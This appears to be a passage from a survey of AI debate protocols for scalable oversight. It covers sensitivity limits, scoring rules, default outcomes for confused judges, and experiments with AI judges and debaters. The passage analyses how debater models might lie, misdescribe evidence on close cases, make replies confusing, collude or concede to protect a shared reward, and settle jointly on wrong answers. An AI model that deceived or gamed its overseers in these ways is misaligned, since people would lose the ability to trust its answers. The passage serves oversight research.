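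To see why this catches lies, suppose that Alice's overall answer is false and consider all the subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would give the right overall answer, so they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she faces the human judge with a false answer with a probability of at least

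(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = 1/ρ^d.

Bob, the objector, only has to understand the structure of the argument. He doesn't have to know where the error is, so the protocol doesn't require him to know as much as the claimant.

### Two majorities

Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 of them support her claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, because the number of supporting papers must be below 50. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice cites exactly two thirds of a large number of papers, the sensitivity is 4. Checking one paper drawn at random from those she cites will expose a lie about one time in four.

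Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. If the limit is 4, Alice loses before anyone checks a paper, even if all 50 do support her.

| Alice says that her claim has | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Weight of each supporting paper | Sensitivity | Outcome if the limit is 4 |
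|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers | 17 | 1/17 | 3.9 | Bob picks a paper |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 | 1 | 50 | Alice loses at once |
| 99 of 99 papers, where all are necessary | 1 | 1 | 99 | Alice loses at once |

### How many debates it takes

A debate with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. A liar might therefore win 98% of single debates, so the judge needs to see many. If Alice has to win all of them, about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. This is still far less work than checking the complete argument, which has 970,299 parts for people to judge if each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of the three levels.

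Li and colleagues treat the human judgment at the end of a debate as correct by definition, so in their theory an honest Alice with a robust argument wins every debate. But real judges make mistakes. If the judge errs independently in 1% of debates, and a single loss is enough to reject the claim, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of getting through 190 debates without a loss.

Allowing some losses would be better. With this error rate, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take roughly 900 debates. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent. If judges always get a certain kind of question wrong, more debates won't help.

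The number of debates also depends heavily on how many levels the argument has, so a low sensitivity at each level is useful only if there are few levels. When Alice splits a proof into two halves that both have to be correct, the sensitivity is only 2, which is within a limit of 4. But if she does this 20 times in a row and the proof has a single false step, Bob reaches that step about once in a million debates, the same odds as for an objector who guesses in the halving protocol.

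### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol uses close to the minimum number of human judgments. They imagine a single checker who combines the roles of the judge and an honest Bob. The checker sees Alice's whole argument, can discuss it with her without limit, and can consult human judgment m times. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always another possible set of human judgments that reverses the right answer and that the checker would notice with a probability of at most m/ρ^d.

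Suppose the checker has to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both cases. Then

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

A sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 5% require at least 58 consultations. The protocol needed about 190 debates with one human judgment each, so a better design could eliminate at most about two thirds of them.

The proof assumes that no two parts of the argument end in the same question to the human judge, since one answer would then settle several parts. It also assumes that the checker treats human judgment as a black box, so it can ask for judgments but can't inspect how people arrive at them. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes this black-box assumption too. In other areas of computer science, protocols became much more powerful once they could use the inner workings of the computation they were checking. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely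 to carry over to human judgment, because it would require something like reading the code that people run on. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's own computing power.

The bound counts Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. It is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may need only one human judgment but the debaters must work through the entire argument.

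### What honesty earns in each protocol

Both protocols can handle the same class of problems, but they give different guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest strategy has a good reply, but the reply depends on the strategy. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt before she changes again.

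In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can follow the same sampling rule against every possible Alice. If Alice has a robust argument for the truth, she also has a strategy that wins against every possible Bob. Developers can more easily train models to use a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
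| What Bob contributes | Probabilities for the subclaims | A sensitivity calculation and a random choice |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What happens to a fragile argument | Alice can't count on a good payoff | Alice loses at once |
| Honest Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's | Always the same |
| Protection against false claims | On average over many questions | On every question |

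The guarantee for every question matters most to someone using a debate to judge one particular answer. A guarantee that holds only on average allows Alice to be wrong about a small share of questions, and the user can't know whether this is one of them. But even when honesty is a dominant strategy, the training signal for it may be weak. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, honesty might raise Alice's chance of winning a debate only from 98% to 100%.

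### Which true claims fail

Claims in which every part has to be right are the hardest to show robust. A mathematical proof with a thousand steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if Alice presents all the steps at once, and splitting it into levels doesn't reduce the total. The claim that her program returns the median of every valid list has the same problem, since a single list on which it fails makes the claim false. A large set of successful tests could robustly support a weaker claim, such as that the program works on most of the lists people use.

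Bob's side of that dispute is much easier to defend, because he needs only one list on which the program fails. By the same calculation, his argument has a sensitivity of 1, since there is only one answer to check. The robustness requirement therefore rules out arguments with many places where a decisive error could go unnoticed, but it doesn't demand a lot of evidence for every claim.

Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They argue that if people have to judge each piece of evidence by intuition, a conclusion that depends on every piece is very suspect. This argument is persuasive for the 50 papers out of 99, where a few doubtful readings could change the result, but less so for mathematics, where each step can be practically certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can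 verify every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

Alice can sometimes find a more robust argument for the same claim, and she needs only one. Suppose she has three separate lines of evidence. If all three must hold, the sensitivity is 3. If any two are enough, Bob can give each a weight of 1/2, and the sensitivity falls to 1.5. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice supplies enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any single test. Debate training would reward her for finding such arguments, which seems desirable.

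Raising the limit lets in more true claims, but the judge then needs more debates to catch lies. In a debate with three levels, raising the limit from 4 to 10 increases the number of debates needed to catch 95% of lies from 190 to about 3,000. The limit resembles a standard of proof in that stricter limits exclude more true claims, but it restricts the form of the argument rather than how probable the claim must be.

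The demand for robustness can reward dishonesty. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, and the protocol makes Alice say whether a majority does. If she truthfully says yes, she loses at once. If she says no and falsely reports that only 33 papers support it, her argument has a sensitivity of 3.9 and passes the test. She has misdescribed 17 of the 66 papers that she counts as not supporting the claim, so Bob catches her about 26% of the time when a person judges the paper he picks, and she wins the rest. Repeated debates would expose the lie, but if each debate is rewarded separately, Alice learns to lie about close cases. The dominant-strategy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies to Alice only when she has a robust argument for the truth. Letting her say that the evidence is too close to call would remove the problem if that answer earned her more than the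 lie does.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

A person who has one AI system's answer and no objector can also put the burden on the claimant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a rule under which the claimant's explanations count for nothing by themselves. The person asks for details, checks them, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The default is also to reject if time runs out before enough checks have passed.

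The number of checks needed depends on how easily a false claim could pass them. The person starts with an evidence score of 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most q, passing that check multiplies the score by 1/q. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the score has to reach 20. If a false claim passes each check half the time, four passed checks give a score of 16 and five give 32, so the person needs five.

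People make mistakes when checking, so passing a check should count for less. If the person does the check correctly with a probability of at least c, the rule replaces q with 1 − c(1 − q), which assumes that a claim always passes a check done incorrectly. Mistakes can also make a true claim fail, so a longer review protects better against false claims but gives a true claim more chances to be rejected. In one worked example, q is 0.2 and the person does the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and is slightly less reliable on each later check. Any fixed length from 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

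Claims with many necessary parts are a problem here too. Suppose an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser checks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule violates a single requirement, a random check will land on it only about once in 100 tries. The organiser therefore needs more than 300 passed checks to reach a score of 20, but has time for perhaps 20 checks. As a result, the rule rejects all such schedules, even those that meet all 100 requirements.

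The person can still follow up on suspicions during the conversation, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. Questions that only clarify what Alice means don't raise the score. This should make the rule hard to beat with eloquence. However, the rule works only for claims that someone can break into checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and nobody has yet tested whether people can do such reviews reliably.

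Simulations with AI models suggest why the known chance matters. A second model questioned the claimant and accepted or rejected its answer, without prescribed checks or a score. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. With GPT-5.5 as the claimant and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the questioner, the figures were 37% for wrong answers and 73% for right ones. Surviving questioning may be evidence that an answer is true, or it may only mean that the questioner did not know what to ask.

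Under the proposed rule, a schedule can be rejected because it failed a check or because time ran out for checking it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests that software could show the user which happened. A failed check is some evidence against the schedule, while running out of time only means the organiser hasn't seen enough of it to rely on it.

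## Answered objections, the last word and undecided debates

A judge can settle some objections with a check, such as running a program on Bob's input. But often Alice answers an objection with another argument, Bob answers that one, and the judge finds each statement convincing until hearing the next. The verdict may then depend on who spoke last. If the judge can't choose between the sides, the protocol needs a default outcome for contested objections.

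### The advantage of speaking last

Suppose the judge always believes the most recent argument. With a fixed number of turns, the last speaker wins. Ending the debate at random doesn't remove the problem. Let p be the probability that the debate stops after any given statement, and let x be the probability that the next speaker turns out to be the last one. Either the debate stops right after that speaker's statement, or the other debater becomes the next speaker, so

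x = p + (1 − p)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

If p is 0.1, x is about 0.53, so when Alice has just refuted Bob, he wins about 53% of the time if they both keep replying, but is sure to lose if he concedes. In the game of Irving and colleagues, the judge gives a single verdict at the end, so a losing debater risks nothing by continuing to argue, truthfully or not.

A time limit can decide a debate just as arbitrarily. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* imagined a debate that opens with a ten-minute argument and in which each refutation takes twice as long as the argument it answers. The first six statements would take ten and a half hours, and whoever made the last statement that fit within the limit would win.

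### Demski's game

Demski scores each argument separately so that a beaten debater would rather concede. He argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that nobody can safely train an AI system just to attack proposals, because it would learn to argue convincingly against almost anything. He therefore assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning an argument that makes the judge reject it unless someone defeats the defeater. Bad defeaters have defeaters too. This assumption extends Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violated our values, someone could explain to us how.

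The game has these rules:

1. Alice makes a proposal, and the debaters then take turns.
2. The debate stops with some probability after each turn, or when neither debater has more to say.
3. The judge rates each new statement as if nobody will defeat it.
4. A convincing defeater earns 1 point and costs the opponent 2, as described earlier, while a concession or an unconvincing statement scores nothing.

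In Demski's example, a person has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it.

| Turn | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice suggests buying a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Bob says the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| Alice says a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts | −1 | −1 |
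| Bob concedes | −1 | −1 |

Alice's proposal stands again because she defeated the objection to it (this is called reinstatement in Dung's frameworks). But the two debaters finish with equal scores, so the scores can't serve as the verdict on the kitten and only determine what the debaters learn. Bob would have done better to concede at once, which would have kept his score at zero, and he would have gained a point if Alice had had no reply.

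Alice also has something like a burden of production. In the comments, Demski says that if she merely stated an answer, Bob could earn a point by noting that she had given no argument for it.

### Why a defeat costs two points

Suppose Alice has just defeated Bob's argument, and he can think of a false reply that the judge would find convincing. He gains 1 point for it straight away. With probability p the debate then stops and he keeps the point. Otherwise Alice refutes him and he loses L points. The reply is worth

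1 − L(1 − p)

to him on average, while conceding is worth nothing.

If L is 1, the lie is worth p, which is positive whenever the debate has any chance of stopping, so Bob should always lie. This is the zero-sum version of the game, in which one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Raising both the gain and the loss to 2 points doesn't help, because the lie is then worth 2p. If L is 2 while the gain stays at 1, the lie is worth 2p − 1, which is negative for every p below one half. With a 10% chance of stopping, the lie is worth 0.1 points when L is 1 and −0.8 points when L is 2.

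The scores add up over the debate, so this calculation is the same on every turn no matter how badly Bob has done before, and being caught in one lie gives him no extra reason to tell another.

The calculation assumes that Alice will always refute the lie if she gets the chance. If she succeeds only with probability r, the lie is worth 1 − 2r(1 − p). With a 10% chance of stopping, Bob should lie unless r is more than 56%.

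### When an attack is worth making

If we ignore the small chance that the debate stops, an attack gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses 2 if the opponent refutes it. It is worth making only if success is more than twice as likely as a refutation, whether or not the refutation would be honest.

Suppose honest arguments convince the judge 80% of the time and dishonest ones 30%. If Alice has lied, Bob can expect to gain 0.8 points by exposing her and to lose 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to a dishonest reply, so he should speak up. If she has told the truth, he can expect to gain only 0.3 points by attacking her and to lose 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to an honest reply, so he should concede. The incentives are right in both cases, but if dishonest arguments convince the judge 45% of the time, Bob can expect to lose more than he gains by exposing a lie, even though the judge is still much easier to convince with the truth.

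Demski concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He notes that lies vary, so a general guarantee would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation. The odds also depend on what the other debater usually does. If debaters rarely attempt dishonest replies, Bob can expose lies with little risk of losing 2 points.

### Shah's objections

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned in the comments whether the unequal scoring achieves anything. His argument depends on whether honest arguments also have convincing replies.

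If a dishonest debater eventually runs out of objections, the honest debater gets the last word in a long enough debate. An ordinary zero-sum debate with one verdict at the end then already favours honesty, since the dishonest debater may well argue to the end but still loses.

Shah argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. In his view, nothing in the game would then distinguish an honest strategy from a dishonest one, so there would always be an equally good strategy that lies at least some of the time. He expected that either the second debater would concede whatever the first one said, or both would reply forever and the last speaker would win.

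Shah also pointed out that the penalty can keep Bob from challenging a lie if he fears Alice's next reply. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". If Bob is sure to convince the judge at first, he should speak only when Alice has less than a 50% chance of defeating him afterwards. For Bob to challenge every lie, her chance would have to be below 50% for each one.

Demski then moved to a weaker claim, that convincing lies may exist but be harder to find during training than honest refutations. A model that had become honest might never learn to lie well, because small, clumsy lies would only lose it points. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this. The penalty was meant to stop dishonest debaters from arguing forever, but they couldn't do that anyway if lies really are harder to find. In a note added to the essay, he conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer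 non-zero-sum scoring.

Shah seems right about the theory's ideal players. The calculation with p and L still shows that a small penalty for conceding and a large one for losing can deter a debater from gambling on the last word, but only when the opponent is likely to expose the lie.

### Conceding too early

When both debaters are honest in Demski's game, Alice proposes something sound and Bob concedes at the first opportunity. If both are afraid of losing points, Bob concedes just as early even though Alice's proposal is unsound. Developers would see the same short transcripts either way. They could test Bob by giving Alice some claims they know to be false, but short debates also give him little practice at exposing lies.

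Demski thought this shouldn't slow training much, because Bob gains by speaking up as soon as Alice makes a mistake. But Bob gains only if he is good enough to win the exchange that follows. Demski compared the bad case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other more. Here a debater can gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2, and the opponent's safest response is to leave.

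A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's debate rules raised the usual worry that debaters may collude in games that aren't zero-sum. Demski replied that this treats the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each move only for its immediate result, models in a prisoner's dilemma learn to defect. But early concessions don't require collusion, since Bob can concede purely to protect his own score.

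One advantage of letting Bob concede is that neither debater needs to lie, so developers could penalise lying in both if they had a reliable way to detect it inside a model. In a debate between two rival answers, one debater often has to defend a false answer, and a penalty for lying could keep that debater from learning to compete at all. The advantage disappears if the rules make Bob propose a different answer before he may concede.

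### Draws and shared penalties

Vojtěch Kovařík argued in 2020 that penalising both debaters for leaving the judge confused would break debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes his argument, which would apply if the judge couldn't tell whether Alice's median program uses exact arithmetic. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it would confuse the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose.

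The example works if the 5% is Bob's gain in the debates where the judge isn't confused. Suppose he wins half his debates when he doesn't mention the flaw. If he mentions it, he confuses the judge in 10% of debates and wins 55% of the rest, which is 49.5% of the total. If confusion leads to a draw worth half a win, his average result rises to 0.545, so he should mention the flaw. If both debaters lose instead, his average is 0.495, and he does slightly better by staying silent. More generally, a shared loss gives Bob a reason to stay silent whenever he would win more than 45% of the time without mentioning the flaw. But if the 5% were his gain over all debates, including those where the judge is confused, he would mention the flaw under either rule unless confusion was worse for him than an ordinary loss.

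The same method can compare other default outcomes. The last column below is for the case where Bob has an empty objection, which confuses the judge 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.

| If the judge is confused | Bob stays silent | Bob mentions a real flaw | Bob makes an empty objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| Both lose | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| Alice loses | 0.50 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
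| Bob loses | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.45 |

Making Alice lose when the judge is confused encourages Bob to mention real flaws, but also to be confusing. Putting the burden of persuasion on Bob, so that he loses instead, discourages both. It also gives Alice a reason to make her replies hard to follow, since she wins whenever the judge is confused. Making both debaters lose removes that reason but leaves Bob's incentives the same, so he is still discouraged from mentioning flaws that are difficult to explain.

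A draw works best in this example because it rewards only the real objection. It works less well when one side is far behind. If Bob has a 20% chance of winning, an empty objection that produces a draw 10% of the time raises his average result from 0.20 to 0.23.

Demski accepted the case against penalising both debaters for an unclear debate, but not Kovařík's broader conclusion that any departure from zero-sum rewards risks making debaters protect their joint reward instead of pointing out flaws. He admitted that the criticism applies to his own game when the debaters aren't already honest. The argument for zero-sum rewards doesn't determine which zero-sum default to choose, since a draw, a loss for Alice and a loss for Bob all keep the total reward constant.

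### Judges who should say "I don't know"

Judges can only call a draw if they notice that they are confused. Shah suggested that Demski's judge was unreliable partly because the game forced a judgment, and that the judge could call a draw by saying "I don't know" and splitting the reward. Demski was concerned about judges who are wrong but feel sure. He imagines someone who asks an AI system for the shortest route through a set of cities, but who approves any route the system describes as "peaceful" without checking its length, and so would never ask for a draw.

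Some questions have true answers that no argument could establish. Demski's example is what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the answer is fish, neither debater could show it. Shah replied that we should want the debaters to answer that nobody can tell from the available information. If Alice gives this answer and Bob disputes it, she can challenge him to do better, and when he fails, the judge can accept her answer. The judge then reaches a verdict about what people can know and doesn't have to declare a draw over what Plato ate.

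The reward and the decision to use Alice's program can have different defaults. Developers might split the reward between the debaters, so that neither gains by confusing the judge in an even debate, and still refuse to run the program until someone settles the point about precision.

### Opening another debate or asking a person

The protocol can also make the contested point the subject of a new debate. In the median example, Alice would have to show which part of her code does the exact arithmetic, and the judge would no longer need to consider the rest. If each debate had a 20% chance of ending undecided, independent of the others, two further debates would leave only 0.8% of points open. But a point that confuses the judge once may well do so again, which would leave more points open.

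Demski suggests letting the judge open smaller debates while deciding the main one. Developers would first train debaters with an unaided judge, until they could trust any claim that one further statement would refute if it were false. They would then freeze those debaters and let the judge consult them while the next generation trains on harder questions. A commenter objected that this amounts to assuming that the answers to the smaller debates are true. Demski agreed that letting the judge consult the first debaters before they were trustworthy would raise similar problems.

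It can be unclear what the next debate should be about. Demski imagines that Alice defends 2 + 2 = 4 in three steps: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. Bob says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of Alice's steps is wrong, Bob says he doesn't know, because she may be hiding an error somewhere in a huge argument. He then asks her which of his steps is wrong. An honest Alice could easily answer that here, but in a harder case Bob could support each false step with another argument of the same kind and never reach a step that the judge can check.

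Requiring debaters to attack a specific step would prevent this. Shah instead suggested examining both arguments in parallel, which takes twice the resources. Alice could also ask Bob how long his argument is, but he can name a length that the debate doesn't have time to reach.

If more debate doesn't help, the protocol can pass the disputed point to a person who has the time or expertise to settle it. A losing debater would welcome this if there were no penalty for asking, so the rules need to discourage needless requests. Suppose each debater can either accept a draw, worth 0.5, or ask for an expert who is right 90% of the time and awards the winner 1 point. A debater who knowingly defends the truth expects 0.9 from the expert, and one who knowingly lies expects 0.1. Only the honest debater should ask, so a request is evidence of honesty. This fails when both debaters sincerely believe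 they are right.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to leave the judge with fewer contested points. They borrowed from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties find the crux of a dispute, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, has no fixed claimant and objector:

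1. Two strong models answer the same multiple-choice question independently and give their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific conflict. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument, or that neither is convincing.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
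5. A weaker model reads their final positions and gives the verdict. It may reject an answer that both accept.

In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. One question asked for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o defended 6. By the fourth round, GPT-4o called Claude's solution valid but objected to its use of fractions. It had conceded the main point, but the rules required it to keep defending 6.

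The experiments covered 620 questions on which exactly one of two models was right at first. They came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In double consultancy, the judge read five turns of argument from each model, but the models didn't interact. The figures for each test below are averages over both pairs and both judges.

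| Percentage correct | GPQA | SuperGPQA | HLE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24 | 17 | 17 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 57 | 52 | 38 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 56 | 59 | 55 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 71 | 66 | 49 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model of the pair alone | 63 | 69 | 62 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, pair and judge, but debate was a weak baseline. A judge choosing at random would have scored 50%, because one of the two answers was always right. Always choosing the stronger model's answer would have beaten Disagreement Resolution overall, although a real overseer might not know which model was stronger.

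Jiang and colleagues also ran a balanced test in which each model was right about half the time, so always following either one would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution scored 66% to 77% on GPQA and 60% to 67% on SuperGPQA, so the exchange helped identify the right answer. On HLE it scored only 34% to 52%.

### Agreement as the new default

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models agreed by the end of the debate in 607 of 619 completed cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. In the 12 cases where they still disagreed, the judge was instructed to decide immediately which side had the stronger reasoning, relying more on logical coherence than on knowledge of the subject. It could call both sides flawed but still had to pick one of the answer options, so it could not declare a draw or ask for more evidence. In all 12 cases, it chose one of the two models' answers.

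The default for contested points therefore hardly affected the results. If 2% of cases stay open, a judge who always gets them right gains only one percentage point over a judge who tosses a coin. The accuracy figures imply about 229 wrong verdicts in the 619 cases, and in at least 215 of these both models had settled on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

Whether agreement is good evidence depends on whether models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The paper's counts of how often each model kept or changed its answer allow a comparison:

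| Model | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

On these figures, a concession by GPT-4o is almost no evidence of who was right, while a concession by Kimi is informative. This fits Disagreement Resolution's scores, which were 67.6% with GLM and Kimi, slightly higher than Kimi alone, but 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude, well below Claude alone.

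The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge much. Jiang and colleagues scored each move by the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting high confidence as 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25. GLM-4.6's scores are possible only if it reported high confidence in more than 90% of its moves, both when its final answer was right and when it was wrong.

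Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the debaters, it beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate won by about 3 points for stronger ones. A judge who can follow the arguments is worse off when the debaters settle their dispute before the judge has decided it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models sincerely try to find the truth, and they didn't train any model on the outcome. If developers rewarded both models for reaching agreement, each could earn the reward by giving in, which is the kind of joint interest that Kovařík warned about. Rewarding them only when the shared answer is right would avoid this, but someone would already have to know the answer.

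## How human and AI judges treat objections in experiments

The judge in Jiang and colleagues' main test almost never rejected an answer that both models accepted. Judges have habits like this whatever the debate's rules, and stating a burden of proof in the protocol may have little effect on them.

The most detailed evidence about AI judges comes from Elasky and colleagues. In their debates, Alice writes a solution, and Bob reads it and decides whether to agree. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Bob can't change sides, and he is told that he loses if he objects to a solution that the judge accepts, so he has a reason to agree when he sees no flaw. In the consultancies, Alice also defends her own solution.

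The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so Bob's only advantage was noticing things the judge missed.

### Two opposite burdens

The judge's instructions placed the burden of persuasion on Bob in the code task and on Alice in the logic task. The code judge could reject a program only on the basis of a concrete input and a trace of the wrong output, and was told to "lean toward 'correct'" when in doubt. The logic judge was told not to accept a grid just because the story behind it was plausible. It had to work out the rule from the examples and check the grid against it, and one verified mismatch was enough to reject the grid.

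Nearly all the logic judges' errors in debates were acceptances of wrong grids. The two judges wrongly accepted 8.3% and 18.5% of all grids, and wrongly rejected 0% and 0.8%. If doubt had decided many cases, the logic judges would have erred mainly by rejecting right grids, and the code judges by accepting wrong programs. According to Elasky and colleagues, in at least 89% of the logic judges' wrong acceptances, the judge had adopted Alice's rule and checked her grid against it. The burden of persuasion had little effect because these judges apparently thought they had done the required check.

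The judges' bias toward accepting or rejecting answers also changed with what they read. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the grid, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. When Alice also defended her grid and nobody opposed her, wrong rejections fell to 2.5% and wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. Gemini 3 Flash's error rates shifted the same way.

### Why accuracy can hide a default

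Roughly 74% of the programs in the debates with Qwen3.5-122B are correct, so a judge who accepts every program without reading it is right about 74% of the time. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well on accuracy by always giving the same verdict.

Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. The F1 score for one verdict, such as "incorrect", is

2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is how often the judge gives that verdict rightly, f is how often the judge gives it wrongly, and m is how often the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

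| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 74% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Rejects 16 of the 26 wrong programs and 16 of the 74 right ones | 74% | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

A judge who accepts everything gets a low macro-F1, but developers can't choose a default from that score. The right default depends on how bad each kind of error is. The two judges do equal damage if the errors are equally bad, but if accepting a wrong program is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the judge who accepts everything does more than twice as much damage as the other.

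### Where the objector helped

Debate beat consultancy on three of the five model pairings. The table shows error rates as percentages of all verdicts, with the consultancy rate before each arrow and the debate rate after it.

| Claimant and objector | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts with real checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
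| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 67% → 53% |

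In the three pairings that gained from debate, most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. Because most answers were right, the drop is larger as a share of the wrong ones. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly six in ten of the wrong programs after consultancies and a third of them after debates.

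Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. Bob must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check what he says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A further test fits it. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed Bob less.

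The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own work, such as tracing the code. On the two unsuccessful pairings, they did less of this after Bob spoke, and tended instead to report what the debaters said and choose between them. Claude Opus assigned these labels and nobody checked them by hand, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss as noise.

The judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of Bob, so a judge who always copied his verdict would have done about as well, at least on these tasks. Copying would have worked only because Bob was free to agree, and he objected in 21% to 30% of these debates. If the protocol assigned him to object every time, a judge who copied him would reject everything.

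### Objections that nobody answered

In the version without rebuttals, the judges saw only Alice's solution and Bob's opening assessment. On the three successful pairings, their verdicts matched those of the full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. The judges apparently didn't need Alice's reply, and they didn't treat its absence as a concession.

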